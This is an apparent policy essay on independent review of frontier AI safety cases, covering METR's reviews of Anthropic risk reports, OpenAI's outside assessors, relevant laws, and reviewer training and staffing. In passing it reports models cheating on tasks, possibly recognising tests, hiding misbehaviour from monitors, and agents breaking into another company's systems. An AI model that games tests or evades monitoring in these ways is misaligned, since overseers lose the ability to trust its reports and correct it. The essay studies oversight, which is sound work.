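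To check the scope, the reviewer compares the case with the model the developer plans to release and how people will use it. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 listed conditions under which its conclusion would also hold for later models. METR thought the list was missing the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model on a large scale. Another company might have weaker safeguards, which could give a Claude model more opportunity for sabotage. METR cited Anthropic's 2025 report as the precedent, so comparing the two documents was enough to find the gap.

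Reviewers need the full text of an argument to test it, but they don't need access to the model. In the third review, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level AI researcher and therefore could not fully automate AI research. It concluded that this was enough to consider the risk from automated research in any field low for now. METR found two gaps that meant this conclusion could be false even if all the subclaims were true. First, Anthropic had not argued that AI systems would automate AI research before other research, such as dangerous work in biology. Second, a model that did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction might speed up AI progress enormously without meeting the definition of full automation.

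The reviewer next looks for reasons to doubt claims that seem well supported. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment. METR was uncertain about this, because a model may recognise artificial scenarios and because Opus 4.6 had misbehaved in ways that the assessment had not caught. While measuring the length of tasks the model could complete, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for its predecessor. METR warned that the comparison was loose because its equipment and its methods of detecting cheating had changed in between, but a reviewer can show that an assessment missed something without knowing the precise rate.

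Some of the most useful material for reviewers was private. Anthropic told METR that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could covertly complete a harmful side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score implied. METR rightly worried slightly less about the model, but also thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

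METR's reviews of Anthropic covered reproducing evidence less than any other step. METR relied mainly on documents, on answers, and on measurements it had made for other purposes. In 2025 it considered testing Anthropic's monitors with its own collection of examples of misbehaviour, but decided against it because the examples did not match what the monitors were meant to detect. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

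Even so, METR learned things from the underlying data that the summaries had left out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to rule out dangerous research ability in Opus 4.6, and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. But five had first given answers that suggested it might. Anthropic followed up with those five and counted all of them as negative, although one never directly answered the question. The lowest option on the form was a chance of "<50%", so somebody who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher within three months would have counted as a "no". Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached the threshold.

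A reviewer with model access must still choose which tests to rerun. If three of a case's 30 test reports contain a serious error and the reviewer reruns five tests at random, the chance of including at least one of the flawed ones is only about 43%. A better approach is to rerun the tests whose results would overturn the conclusion if they were wrong, without telling the developer in advance which tests those are. The reviewer also needs the tools the developer used. Many earlier outside evaluations treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), and such a test shows little about a model that carries out long tasks using its own software.

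In 2025, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its argument depended on. METR asked the company to confirm, for example, that it had not trained the model in any way that would quietly reduce a dangerous capability, and that it knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on that reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The correction mattered because such pressure can teach a model to leave signs of misbehaviour out of the text that monitors read.

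METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time of publication, and it revealed no substantial inconsistency. One interview can't confirm a whole checklist, but the method is good because a company is less likely to slant its answers when any of its engineers might contradict them.

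### What METR decided and what changed

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion all three times. The third time, however, METR (2026) judged the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this" and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of research.

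A regulator in the same position should refuse the case, even if it also thinks the model is safe, because the developer has the burden of proof and had not met it. The regulator could let the developer resubmit with the missing evidence, which might have been quick here. But evidence from months of public use can only support a decision to keep a model in service, so a developer that counts on getting it later is releasing the model before making the argument for its safety.

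None of the three reviews came before a release, so they could improve the documents but could not prevent anyone from using the models. Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks when METR finished its second review, and METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion without the experience of those weeks.

METR's reviews improved the documents. METR raised six significant and 17 minor issues with a draft of the 2025 report, and had three significant and nine minor ones left at the end, some of them new. In 2026 Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and revised its sabotage report within a week of receiving METR's draft, after which METR withdrew two significant and six minor issues. The two most serious disagreements remained. METR still thought that the tests might be unreliable if the model recognised them, and that a small staff survey was a poor way to show what the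 model could not do. Resolving these would have required new experiments, whereas most of the issues that METR withdrew needed clearer reasoning or more disclosure. A reviewer who cannot delay a release will probably see this pattern often, because companies can revise text faster than they can run new experiments.

Conditional acceptance, the middle option between acceptance and refusal, also requires someone to check later that the conditions have been met. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the two organisations had not verified this. A reviewer that accepts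 a case on condition that the developer fixes something should reserve a few days for a second visit, and the acceptance should expire if that visit never takes place.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI has supported some independent testing of unfinished models since GPT-4, but letting outsiders work inside the company is much newer. After the July security incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, the critic of safety cases quoted earlier, investigated on OpenAI's premises. They had two days at first and six in total. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt said was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They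 were investigating an incident, not a safety case, but a reviewer with a week to read a full case would also be tempted to leave much of the analysis to AI agents.

The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 give the assessors longer. They divide the work as follows:

| Assessor | Remit | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to subvert control, whether tests or internal use reveal this, and whether monitors would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
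| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with a second study of monitoring still under discussion | Models from stages of that run, with test and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Selected models, test results and safety case documentation |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models, to find and correct faults during training | Described by Goodfire only as "deep access" to models and systems |

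METR can set its own priorities within the agreed training run. A second Transluce study, planned for early 2027, would look at how OpenAI uses test results to decide on a release. This is the closest any of the four comes to reviewing a decision.

Buhl and colleagues write that an outside organisation can supply evidence for a safety case, advise the reviewer on a particular question, or review the whole case. OpenAI's four assessors will mostly supply evidence and advice, which could be very useful to a reviewer of the whole case if OpenAI appoints one.

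Apollo's terms have been made public in the most detail. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reported that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and follow-up questions on confidential matters go through the company. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

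Apollo will publish two reports. It cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits the findings. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but the most valuable information an employee can give a reviewer is often something the company doesn't know or doesn't want to confirm. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some findings but writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

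OpenAI's general policy is to pay outside assessors with money or subsidised computing power and not to tie payment to their results, according to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing company. Under the November agreements, OpenAI also supplies Apollo and Transluce with the tools and computing power for their tests.

Anthropic had gone further a month earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. In September, Sam Altman had promised assessors similar access at OpenAI. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October regard the November terms as a retreat from that promise. They know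 how the company works, and two of their criticisms, about restricted staff contact and narrow remits, match the published terms. But they have an obvious grievance against OpenAI, as does Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing the company.

### Who chooses, pays and edits the reviewer

Developers currently choose their own reviewers, which would be a problem even if every reviewer were honest. Suppose a safety case has a serious flaw, and each of four reviewers independently has a 70% chance of noticing it. If the developer consulted all four privately, there would be a 76% chance that at least one missed the flaw, and the developer could publish only the most favourable review. To prevent this, the existence of each review should be public from the start. Anthropic allowed METR to mention both of its 2026 reviews while they were in progress, so outsiders would have noticed if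 either had never been published.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR has similar access but less independence. A bank does not choose its inspectors and cannot remove them, and their regulator can impose penalties, whereas METR can stay only as long as Anthropic consents.

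Payment creates a milder version of the same dependence. A reviewer that gets most of its income from one developer could lose its next contract by writing a harsh report, even if no payment depends on the current result. Anthropic addresses this by requiring evaluators to be independent, for instance by not owning shares in the company or receiving funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. That works for a few nonprofits with donors, but donors are unlikely to pay for reviews of every developer's safety case every year. A more lasting option is a levy, in which developers would pay into a common fund and a regulator would use it to choose and pay the reviewers, much as Britain's nuclear industry pays for the inspectors who judge its safety cases.

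Goodfire illustrates a different conflict of interest. It will help OpenAI find and correct faults in training, so if it later reviewed that training, it would partly be reviewing its own work. According to Mowshowitz, The Information also reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. That suggests Goodfire values its independence, but reviewers in general will find it harder to criticize a company that might pay a lot to acquire them.

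Financial auditing faced the same problems after Enron collapsed in 2001. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. It also puts a committee of the company's board in charge of hiring and paying the auditor, and requires the partner leading the audit to hand over the role after five years. Applied to frontier AI, the first rule would stop one organisation from both debugging a model and judging its safety case. The second would take the choice of reviewer away from the managers who want to release the model, although the board also profits from the release.

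Confidentiality has caused the longest arguments. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets. Some control is reasonable, since a reviewer who has seen how a company trains its models could accidentally help competitors, and details of a weakness could help attackers. But a company can also easily cite confidentiality to remove facts that are embarrassing.

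METR's terms with Anthropic show how companies and reviewers can narrow that control. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the two reviews of early 2026 but didn't, and the only change was that METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about training. Since October, Anthropic has been unable to veto METR's findings and can only require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover. Less trusted evaluators have weaker rights under Anthropic's three-tier system. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the company's August risk report, still needs permission to publish.

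The pilot at OpenAI had much stricter terms. METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report, published only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Readers of that summary cannot tell whether the missing pages would change their view of the findings. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR addresses this problem by reporting how much the company removed, whether its stated reasons are right, whether it struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether the missing material affects any disagreement. All reviewers could report this while revealing little confidential information.

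Staff also move between AI companies and the organizations that review them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, came from Apollo. Much of the reviewers' knowledge comes from such moves, and a ban would leave reviews to people who have never trained a large model. But a reviewer may go easy on a company that might soon offer them a much better salary. Sarbanes-Oxley partly addresses this risk by generally barring an audit firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year. AI reviewers could agree not to join a company for a year after judging one of its safety cases, though the review body would have to compensate them. They should also declare any shares they still hold from earlier jobs.

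### What the laws ask for

A regulator can ask a developer to prove that it followed certain procedures, such as running a set of tests or keeping to its own safety framework. It can also ask for an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Only the second request is for a safety case, which Buhl and colleagues define as an argument about outcomes. Most current laws and agreements lean towards the first:

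| Law or agreement | What it requires | Outcomes or procedures | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for the most capable general-purpose models | Mostly procedures, although the European Commission can investigate the risk itself | The Commission's AI Office, with outside experts |
| EU code of practice | A report on each model justifying its remaining risk, and usually outside evaluation | Both | The AI Office and the few qualified evaluators |
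| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Better suited to procedures | Auditors who still have to build up the skills |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Voluntary certification by private bodies that the state approves | Partly outcomes | Nobody until the state approves certifiers |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | A public register of AI auditors | Neither, because it regulates auditors | A state agency |
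| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Procedures | Auditors hired by the companies |

The European Union has given its regulator the strongest powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and ask for access to the model and its source code. Under Article 93, it can tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers apply from August 2026. They cover nearly everything a reviewer needs, but developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model. The Commission would therefore usually be judging a model that millions of people already use, and withdrawing a model at that point is much harder than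 delaying its release.

The European code of practice comes closest to requiring a safety case. A developer that signs it must give the AI Office a detailed justification of why a model's severe risks are acceptable, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe or the developer looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. The second exception suggests that the drafters expected evaluators to be scarce. Signing is voluntary and Meta declined, although it still has to comply with the EU AI Act.

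Annual audits, as in Illinois, are a good way to check whether a company does what it says. An auditor could check a year's records to see whether every training run had an approved case, whether the dissenting reports were real and whether anyone overrode a safety limit. But a frontier developer may release several models between audits, so an annual audit would come too late to decide whether most of them should be released. METR needed nine weeks for one section of one risk report. An Illinois auditor who had to give an opinion on the safety of every model would need to work all year, in effect as a resident inspector.

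California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. To meet the bill's outcome-based standard, a certifier would have needed a plan that kept the risk from certified models acceptable. Certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That would have given developers a strong incentive to take part, but also created a market in which they might have preferred the least demanding certifier. The attorney general would have had to notice lax certifiers and withdraw their approval, which takes almost as much expertise as reviewing the safety cases directly.

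AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would have required auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report auditor misconduct. Registration doesn't show whether an auditor can assess a frontier model well, but it would make it easier to keep a record of complaints, and a regulator could later add tests of competence.

Companies that signed the White House accord agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls, and OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of its compliance, according to ITPro. The signatories choose the auditors and the minimum standards for controls. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that every control met the standard even if nobody had argued that the controls were strong enough for the next model.

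Courts may review safety cases before any regulator does. ITPro reported in November that California was suing OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general blamed some 80 incidents on a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI has disputed related criticisms, and no court has yet ruled on the claims. Buhl and colleagues point out that authorities could use a safety case after an incident to decide whether a developer had been negligent. This would give companies a reason to argue carefully, but also to keep doubts out of writing, since opposing lawyers might read them. Legislators could reduce that problem by letting developers cite doubts they recorded and answered as evidence of care.

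### What a receiving body needs besides staff

Auditors and regulators who receive safety cases must be able to keep them secret. A body that holds several developers' cases would attract foreign intelligence services as well as ordinary thieves. It needs to store each company's material separately and record who opens each file. If its staff can read the most dangerous evidence on the developer's premises, it should probably not hold that evidence itself. The EU AI Act already binds the Commission and the experts it appoints to confidentiality, but a legal duty does not prevent theft, so the technical security must be in place before the first case arrives.

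Reviewers should have standing access to models instead of negotiating it each time. Balesni recalled asking colleagues at OpenAI why they were negotiating this when Altman had already promised employee-like access. A regulator could set the terms once, covering the finished model, earlier versions, the model's full reasoning and the developer's own testing tools. The developer could still object to a particular request, but would have to give its reasons in writing by a deadline.

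Regulators of railways, nuclear sites and military aircraft publish guidance so that developers know what the reviewer will look for. Buhl and colleagues suggest that guidance could name standard arguments the regulator considers acceptable and help reviewers catch common mistakes. They also think a regulator could explain its individual decisions, since safety cases are often too long and secret for the public to check.

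METR's reports are a useful start on such guidance. METR grades each major claim on how clear and complete the information is, how good the reasoning is, and whether METR agrees. It rates an issue as minor, significant or critical depending on how much it affects the main conclusion. Because the grades are separate, a reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still find the evidence for it inadequate, as METR did in its third review. The developer then knows whether to change the model or the argument. A regulator would have to add a rule for turning grades into a decision, for example that a case fails if a critical issue is still open or if the developer has not answered a significant one.

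Developers also need a way to appeal, because reviewers will make mistakes and a wrong refusal could cost a company a lot of money. A court can decide whether the regulator followed the law, but few judges could tell whether a test measured what its designers claimed. A small standing panel of engineers and risk specialists who took no part in the original review could answer the technical questions within a few weeks. The model should stay unreleased during the appeal, or companies would appeal every refusal to gain time. The panel should also hear complaints that the regulator was too lenient, because developers will appeal refusals but nobody has a commercial reason to challenge a bad acceptance.

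Reviewers' decisions also need auditing. Buhl and colleagues warn that the judgement involved in reviewing safety cases leaves room for undue favours, and that a regulator may come to depend on the industry for its understanding of good practice. Accident figures will not reveal these problems in time. Auditors could take a sample of accepted cases each year and have a fresh team re-review them, but there are only a few developers, so the sample would be small. Even if 20 repeat reviews found no wrong acceptances, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The auditors would therefore need to add cases with planted errors, which they can produce in any number.

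A new body could not do all of this in its first year. Buhl and colleagues recommend that provisional bodies begin by giving advice and feedback on safety cases, and make decisions later. A government could start by requiring developers to submit their cases, without letting the regulator block a release. Reviewers would learn from real cases and could privately record which ones they would have refused. If the law set a date for the regulator to gain the power to refuse cases, as Parliament did for offshore oil, developers would have a reason to take its advice seriously before then.

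## Skills, training and staff numbers

A government that wants a regulator to start refusing safety cases in two or three years has to recruit and train the reviewers now, because hardly anyone has reviewed a complete case for a frontier model. The work needs seven kinds of expertise. Authors, reviewers and board members need different amounts of each:

| Competence | What it contributes | Author team | Review team | Board member |
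|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Ways the system could cause harm, including ones that no test covers | Expert, from the design stage | Able to notice a missing hazard | Asks who made the list and when |
| Argument construction | Claims that together imply the objective | Expert | Expert | Follows the top levels of the argument |
| Machine learning | Tests that draw out what the model can do | Expert in this model | Has run similar tests on other models | Knows that a low score can mislead |
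| Statistics | Bounds on failure rates, and allowance for related trials | Specialist available | Able to redo the calculations | Can tell risk from confidence |
| Knowledge of the harm | What a real attacker would need, and what the tests leave out | A specialist for each danger | Different specialists | Understands how bad the outcome could be |
| Human factors | How staff, users and attackers really behave | Specialist available | Skilled interviewer | Sees where managers have a reason to hide problems |
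| Law | What the developer must show and what it may keep secret | Adviser available | Adviser available | Knows the board's own powers and duties |

Machine learning skills now include reading long, tedious records of what an agent did. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the booking was correct, so an evaluator could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. A reviewer who has only worked with test scores might accept such a result.

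Human factors is probably the skill AI developers are most likely to overlook. Someone trained in it would have questioned the wording of Anthropic's staff survey before anyone filled it in. They would also have asked whether managers would really let engineers switch off a profitable model.

### Which skills one person must combine

A team can divide most of this expertise among its members. One lawyer can advise on several cases, and a biologist need not know how to draw an argument in GSN. But at least one author and one reviewer should each understand both machine learning and argument construction, because many of the worst mistakes occur when people infer a claim from a test result. A machine-learning researcher may run a test correctly but not notice that the result supports a weaker claim than the one in the safety case, while a safety engineer may build a valid argument on a result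 that is weaker evidence than it seems.

Work by Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety assurance and law, contains examples of both problems. They describe how some AI researchers took a 1997 British defence standard to mean that an evaluation has to confirm only one compelling safety case, after which testing can stop. In fact, the armed forces keep reassessing equipment until they retire it. But Feakins and colleagues also cite the anti-scheming training by OpenAI and Apollo Research as an implicit argument that developers can cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the developer might accept the rest as residual risk. An evaluation specialist would probably have pointed out that the models may have recognised the tests behind these percentages, so the risk in use could be higher.

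Subject experts and test designers can be different people, but they have to work on the test together. A virologist knows which laboratory steps beginners fail at, and a test designer can tell whether a model has just memorised the answer. If the virologist only sends a list of questions, the test may miss the steps that matter.

People who write safety cases need detailed knowledge of one system, and they can ask colleagues why a training run behaved oddly. Reviewers have a few weeks and need broader knowledge, including experience of how several developers' tests have failed. They also have to be willing to tell impressive people that their argument does not work. That willingness is partly a matter of temperament, and an employer can test for it by giving candidates a flawed case and a confident author to question.

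Board members should be able to ask a safety case's reviewer which claim is most likely to be wrong, what happens if it is, and which intended uses the case leaves out. They do not need to become engineers to do this. A day spent reading one sound case and one flawed case, with a reviewer to explain the difference, would probably teach them more than a day of lectures about neural networks.

### How other industries train assessors

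Most safety engineers learn the subject after some years in another branch of engineering. The University of York has taught safety-critical systems engineering at master's level since the 1990s. The teaching covers hazard analysis and safety cases, and much of it is in intensive modules that working engineers can take part-time. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, offers a well-known certificate in functional safety, which concerns the control systems that keep machinery from hurting people. Candidates need about three years' relevant experience, take a course of about four days and pass an exam.

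Experience matters more than passing an exam. Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology publishes competence criteria with three levels: supervised practitioner, practitioner and expert. Engineers must show evidence of past work to reach each level. The criteria cover independent safety assessment, among other functions, so an employer can ask whether an assessor has judged similar systems before and how much supervision they needed.

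Frontier AI lacks the experienced supervisors needed to train safety case reviewers. Suppose a regulator starts with six people who can lead a review, each of whom can train two others in a year. If nobody leaves and the trainees can then train others at the same rate, the regulator has 18 reviewers after one year and 54 after two. More money would not speed this up much, unless it attracted more people who can already do the job.

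### Training for AI

York also runs the most relevant research programme, the UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe AI Systems (SAINTS). It took its first students in 2024 and plans to train about 60 through four-year doctorates. The centre mixes disciplines, and Feakins and colleagues' three-person team includes a member of York Law School. If the centre produces about a dozen graduates a year from 2028, it will be an important source of teachers and senior reviewers. But many of its students will work on cars, robots or hospitals, and the first will graduate too late to help with the next few generations of models.

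Fellowships and short courses are much quicker. MATS, a research programme based in Berkeley and London, pairs people with experienced AI safety researchers for around three months. ARENA, a course in London, spends about five weeks on practical skills such as building evaluations and studying what happens inside models. The Centre for the Governance of AI runs three-month fellowships in policy research, and one winter's fellows commented on a paper about safety cases by Buhl and colleagues. People finish these programmes able to do useful research, but they may never have logged a hazard or judged whether someone else's whole argument is sound. A free online course from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, includes a unit on safety engineering, which is a first step towards joining that subject with AI safety.

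Standards and qualifications for AI auditors have begun to appear. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify companies' AI management systems, including the competence of their auditors. The same year, ISACA, an association of IT auditors, launched an AI qualification for people who already hold an audit qualification. These will help with annual audits of whether a company follows its own procedures, but an auditor could satisfy both sets of requirements without being able to judge whether a model's low score on a virology test is meaningful.

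The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025 covers the whole market for checking AI systems, from recruitment software to frontier models. It lists quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the main problems. The government wanted to move towards professional certification but thought the field was too immature to start there. It planned to form a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to spend £11 million on new assurance methods.

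This order seems sensible, because an exam written before anyone agrees what reviewers should know would mostly test vocabulary. But frontier safety cases need only a few dozen reviewers, and a skills framework for the whole market could easily be too general for them. The consortium could add a specialist level that requires candidates to find planted errors in a realistic case and defend their findings in an interview. It should also require renewal every two years or so, since the skills of a reviewer who learned to test chatbots in 2024 would be out of date by now.

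### Staff at three public bodies

The most obvious places to look for reviewers are AISI in Britain, the Commerce Department's testing centre in the United States and the European Commission's AI Office. The American centre, CAISSI, was called CAISI until its recent change of name. The figures below mix official numbers with one estimate, and the British and European pay figures come from recruitment material and staff pay scales of 2024 and 2025:

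| Body | Staff | Pay | Known turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | More than 100 technical staff | About £65,000 to £145,000 for technical posts | An interim director; no overall rate |
| CAISSI | About 28 posts, estimated from its regular budget | $195,200 at the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington | Two directors left within about three months; no overall rate |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and policy officials | From roughly €4,000 a month before allowances, for specialists on fixed-term contracts | No overall rate |

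The British headcount comes from UK AISI, which says that its technical staff came from leading companies, universities and nonprofits. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. UK AISI was still recruiting researchers in September 2026, according to its job advertisement *Misuse Red Team*. Britain therefore seems to have far more suitable people than the other governments, but they already work full time testing models and doing research. UK AISI would have to stop some of that work or hire more people to review many safety cases.

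NIST, the standards institute that houses the American centre, says only that the centre's teams are small. The estimate of 28 posts comes from dividing the centre's $10 million appropriation by the cost of a technical post, which IFP, a Washington think tank, puts at about $350,000 a year. That cost covers a salary of $195,200 and overheads, but the estimate leaves no money for the computing power to run tests. IFP also counted a temporary loan from another federal fund, which raised the budget for fiscal 2026 to about $15 million, enough for roughly 43 posts. The centre can also use unpaid help. ExecutiveGov reported that the centre was looking for guest researchers and nonprofit partners as well as employees.

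The European total is large partly because it covers everything the AI Office does, including research policy and support for industry. The Commission can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. They have other jobs, so they could advise on a difficult claim in a safety case but not spend weeks reviewing all of it.

### Checking Dean Ball's account of the American centre

In June 2026, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that senior officials had fired the American centre's new director within days. He added that the rest of the staff had "reportedly" been under a stop-work order, and could not even talk to other government agencies, for much of the crisis that followed the release of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could carry out cyberattacks.

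Other reports support what he wrote about the director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* names the director as Collin Burns and cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Accounts differ on whether officials fired him or asked him to resign, but this makes little practical difference. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months.

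The stop-work order is much less certain. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story from earlier the same month, reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments and had made it withdraw an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. But the story's unnamed sources said that staff were still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies, contradicting what Ball had heard. A complete stop might have applied briefly before or after that report. The ban on publishing has better support, because Associated Press found in November that the centre had stopped releasing its research and that in August Congress had started asking why.

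These details matter for recruitment because researchers who join a public body accept lower pay partly for the chance to publish and influence decisions. The centre lost a qualified director because of his experience at a frontier developer, which is the background a reviewer of safety cases needs. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, which would be a noticeable loss for an organisation with a few dozen staff.

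### How many reviewers a regulator needs

The number of full-time reviewers depends on four quantities:

reviewers = developers × cases per developer a year × hours per case ÷ productive hours per reviewer a year

If eight developers each submitted six safety cases a year, a regulator would have 48 to review. If each review took 1,500 hours, and a reviewer had 1,500 productive hours a year after holidays, training and meetings, the regulator would need 48 reviewers.

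Six safety cases a year is realistic and may be too low. Anthropic released at least three frontier models in the first half of 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos and Fable), which is a rate of six a year before counting smaller updates. The number of cases would double if a developer had to make one before employees use a model and another before customers do.

The hours per case are harder to estimate because reviewers publish how many weeks they took but seldom how many hours they worked. METR spent nine weeks on one section of an Anthropic risk report. If two people worked on it full-time, that comes to about 520 hours, and a case covering five such dangers would take 2,600. Apollo's engagement at OpenAI, with six people for four months, comes to 3,000 hours for four claims. These inputs give very different answers:

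| Assumption | Developers | Cases each a year | Hours per case | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 8 | 6 | 1,500 | 48 |
| Only five developers are at the frontier | 5 | 6 | 1,500 | 30 |
| One full review a year, then five updates of 300 hours | 8 | 6 | 500 on average | 16 |
| METR's effort for each of five dangers | 8 | 6 | 2,600 | 83 |
| Separate cases for internal use and release | 8 | 12 | 1,500 | 96 |
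| Apollo's effort for four claims | 8 | 6 | 3,000 | 96 |
| Apollo's effort for twelve claims | 8 | 6 | 9,000 | 288 |

The low figure of 16 is based on the assumption that reviewers can trust most of the earlier case after an update, but nobody has yet shown that they can. The high figure probably overstates the need, because Apollo will do original research into questions without settled methods, whereas many claims in a safety case should be easier to check. A government that had to pick a number today could reasonably plan for 50 to 100 reviewers and count the hours spent on the first few cases. AI tools might reduce those hours, but the evidence on their reliability is too weak to plan on a reduction.

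The formula also assumes that cases arrive evenly. If six people share each 1,500-hour review, it takes them two months, so 48 reviewers form eight teams and an average of eight cases are open at any time. If cases arrived at random and each review started immediately, more than eight would be open about 41% of the time. With only eight teams, some cases would therefore have to wait. With 12 teams, or 72 people, there would be too few teams only about 6% of the time. Developers also tend to respond to one another's releases with their own, so cases would bunch together more than they would if they arrived at random.

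Turnover again raises the number of staff needed. Suppose reviewers do half as much useful work in their first year as they do later. If people stay for four years, a quarter of the staff are always in their first year, and the regulator needs 55 people to do the work of 48 experienced ones. If they stay for only two years, it needs 64.

Developers also need people to write the cases. If writing a case takes twice as long as reviewing it, the eight companies need 96 full-time authors. They will recruit from the same small pool as whoever hires the reviewers, and they can pay much more.

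### Higher pay

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that people who can test AI models can easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP thinks CAISI would have to pay its senior researchers and team leads more than the ordinary federal maximum, and notes that NIST has the legal power to do so.

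But pay alone doesn't explain why Britain has so many more technical staff. AISI's top salary of £145,000 is about $189,000 at $1.30 to the pound, slightly less than the American figure of $195,200. Technology companies generally pay less in London than in San Francisco, so AISI has lower salaries to compete against. AISI also had the money to create over 100 posts, while CAISI received $10 million in each of three years. CAISI also requires American citizenship, which rules out many researchers who trained or work in the United States.

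A regulator should probably pay the few people who can lead a review well above the normal scale, and pay the rest ordinary specialist salaries. It should also protect their right to publish, which costs nothing.

### Fees on developers

At $350,000 per post, 48 reviewers would cost $16.8 million a year, which is more than CAISSI's entire appropriation. Split among eight developers, that is $2.1 million each, or $350,000 per case. A company that spends billions on training can afford this, and the income from developers would grow with the number of cases.

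The older British regulators already pay for expert staff by charging the industry, so fees have the best evidence of any option here. A fixed levy is safer than charging by the case, because a regulator that depended on case fees would have a reason to please the companies it reviews. However, fees can't create experienced reviewers, and legislating for them takes time.

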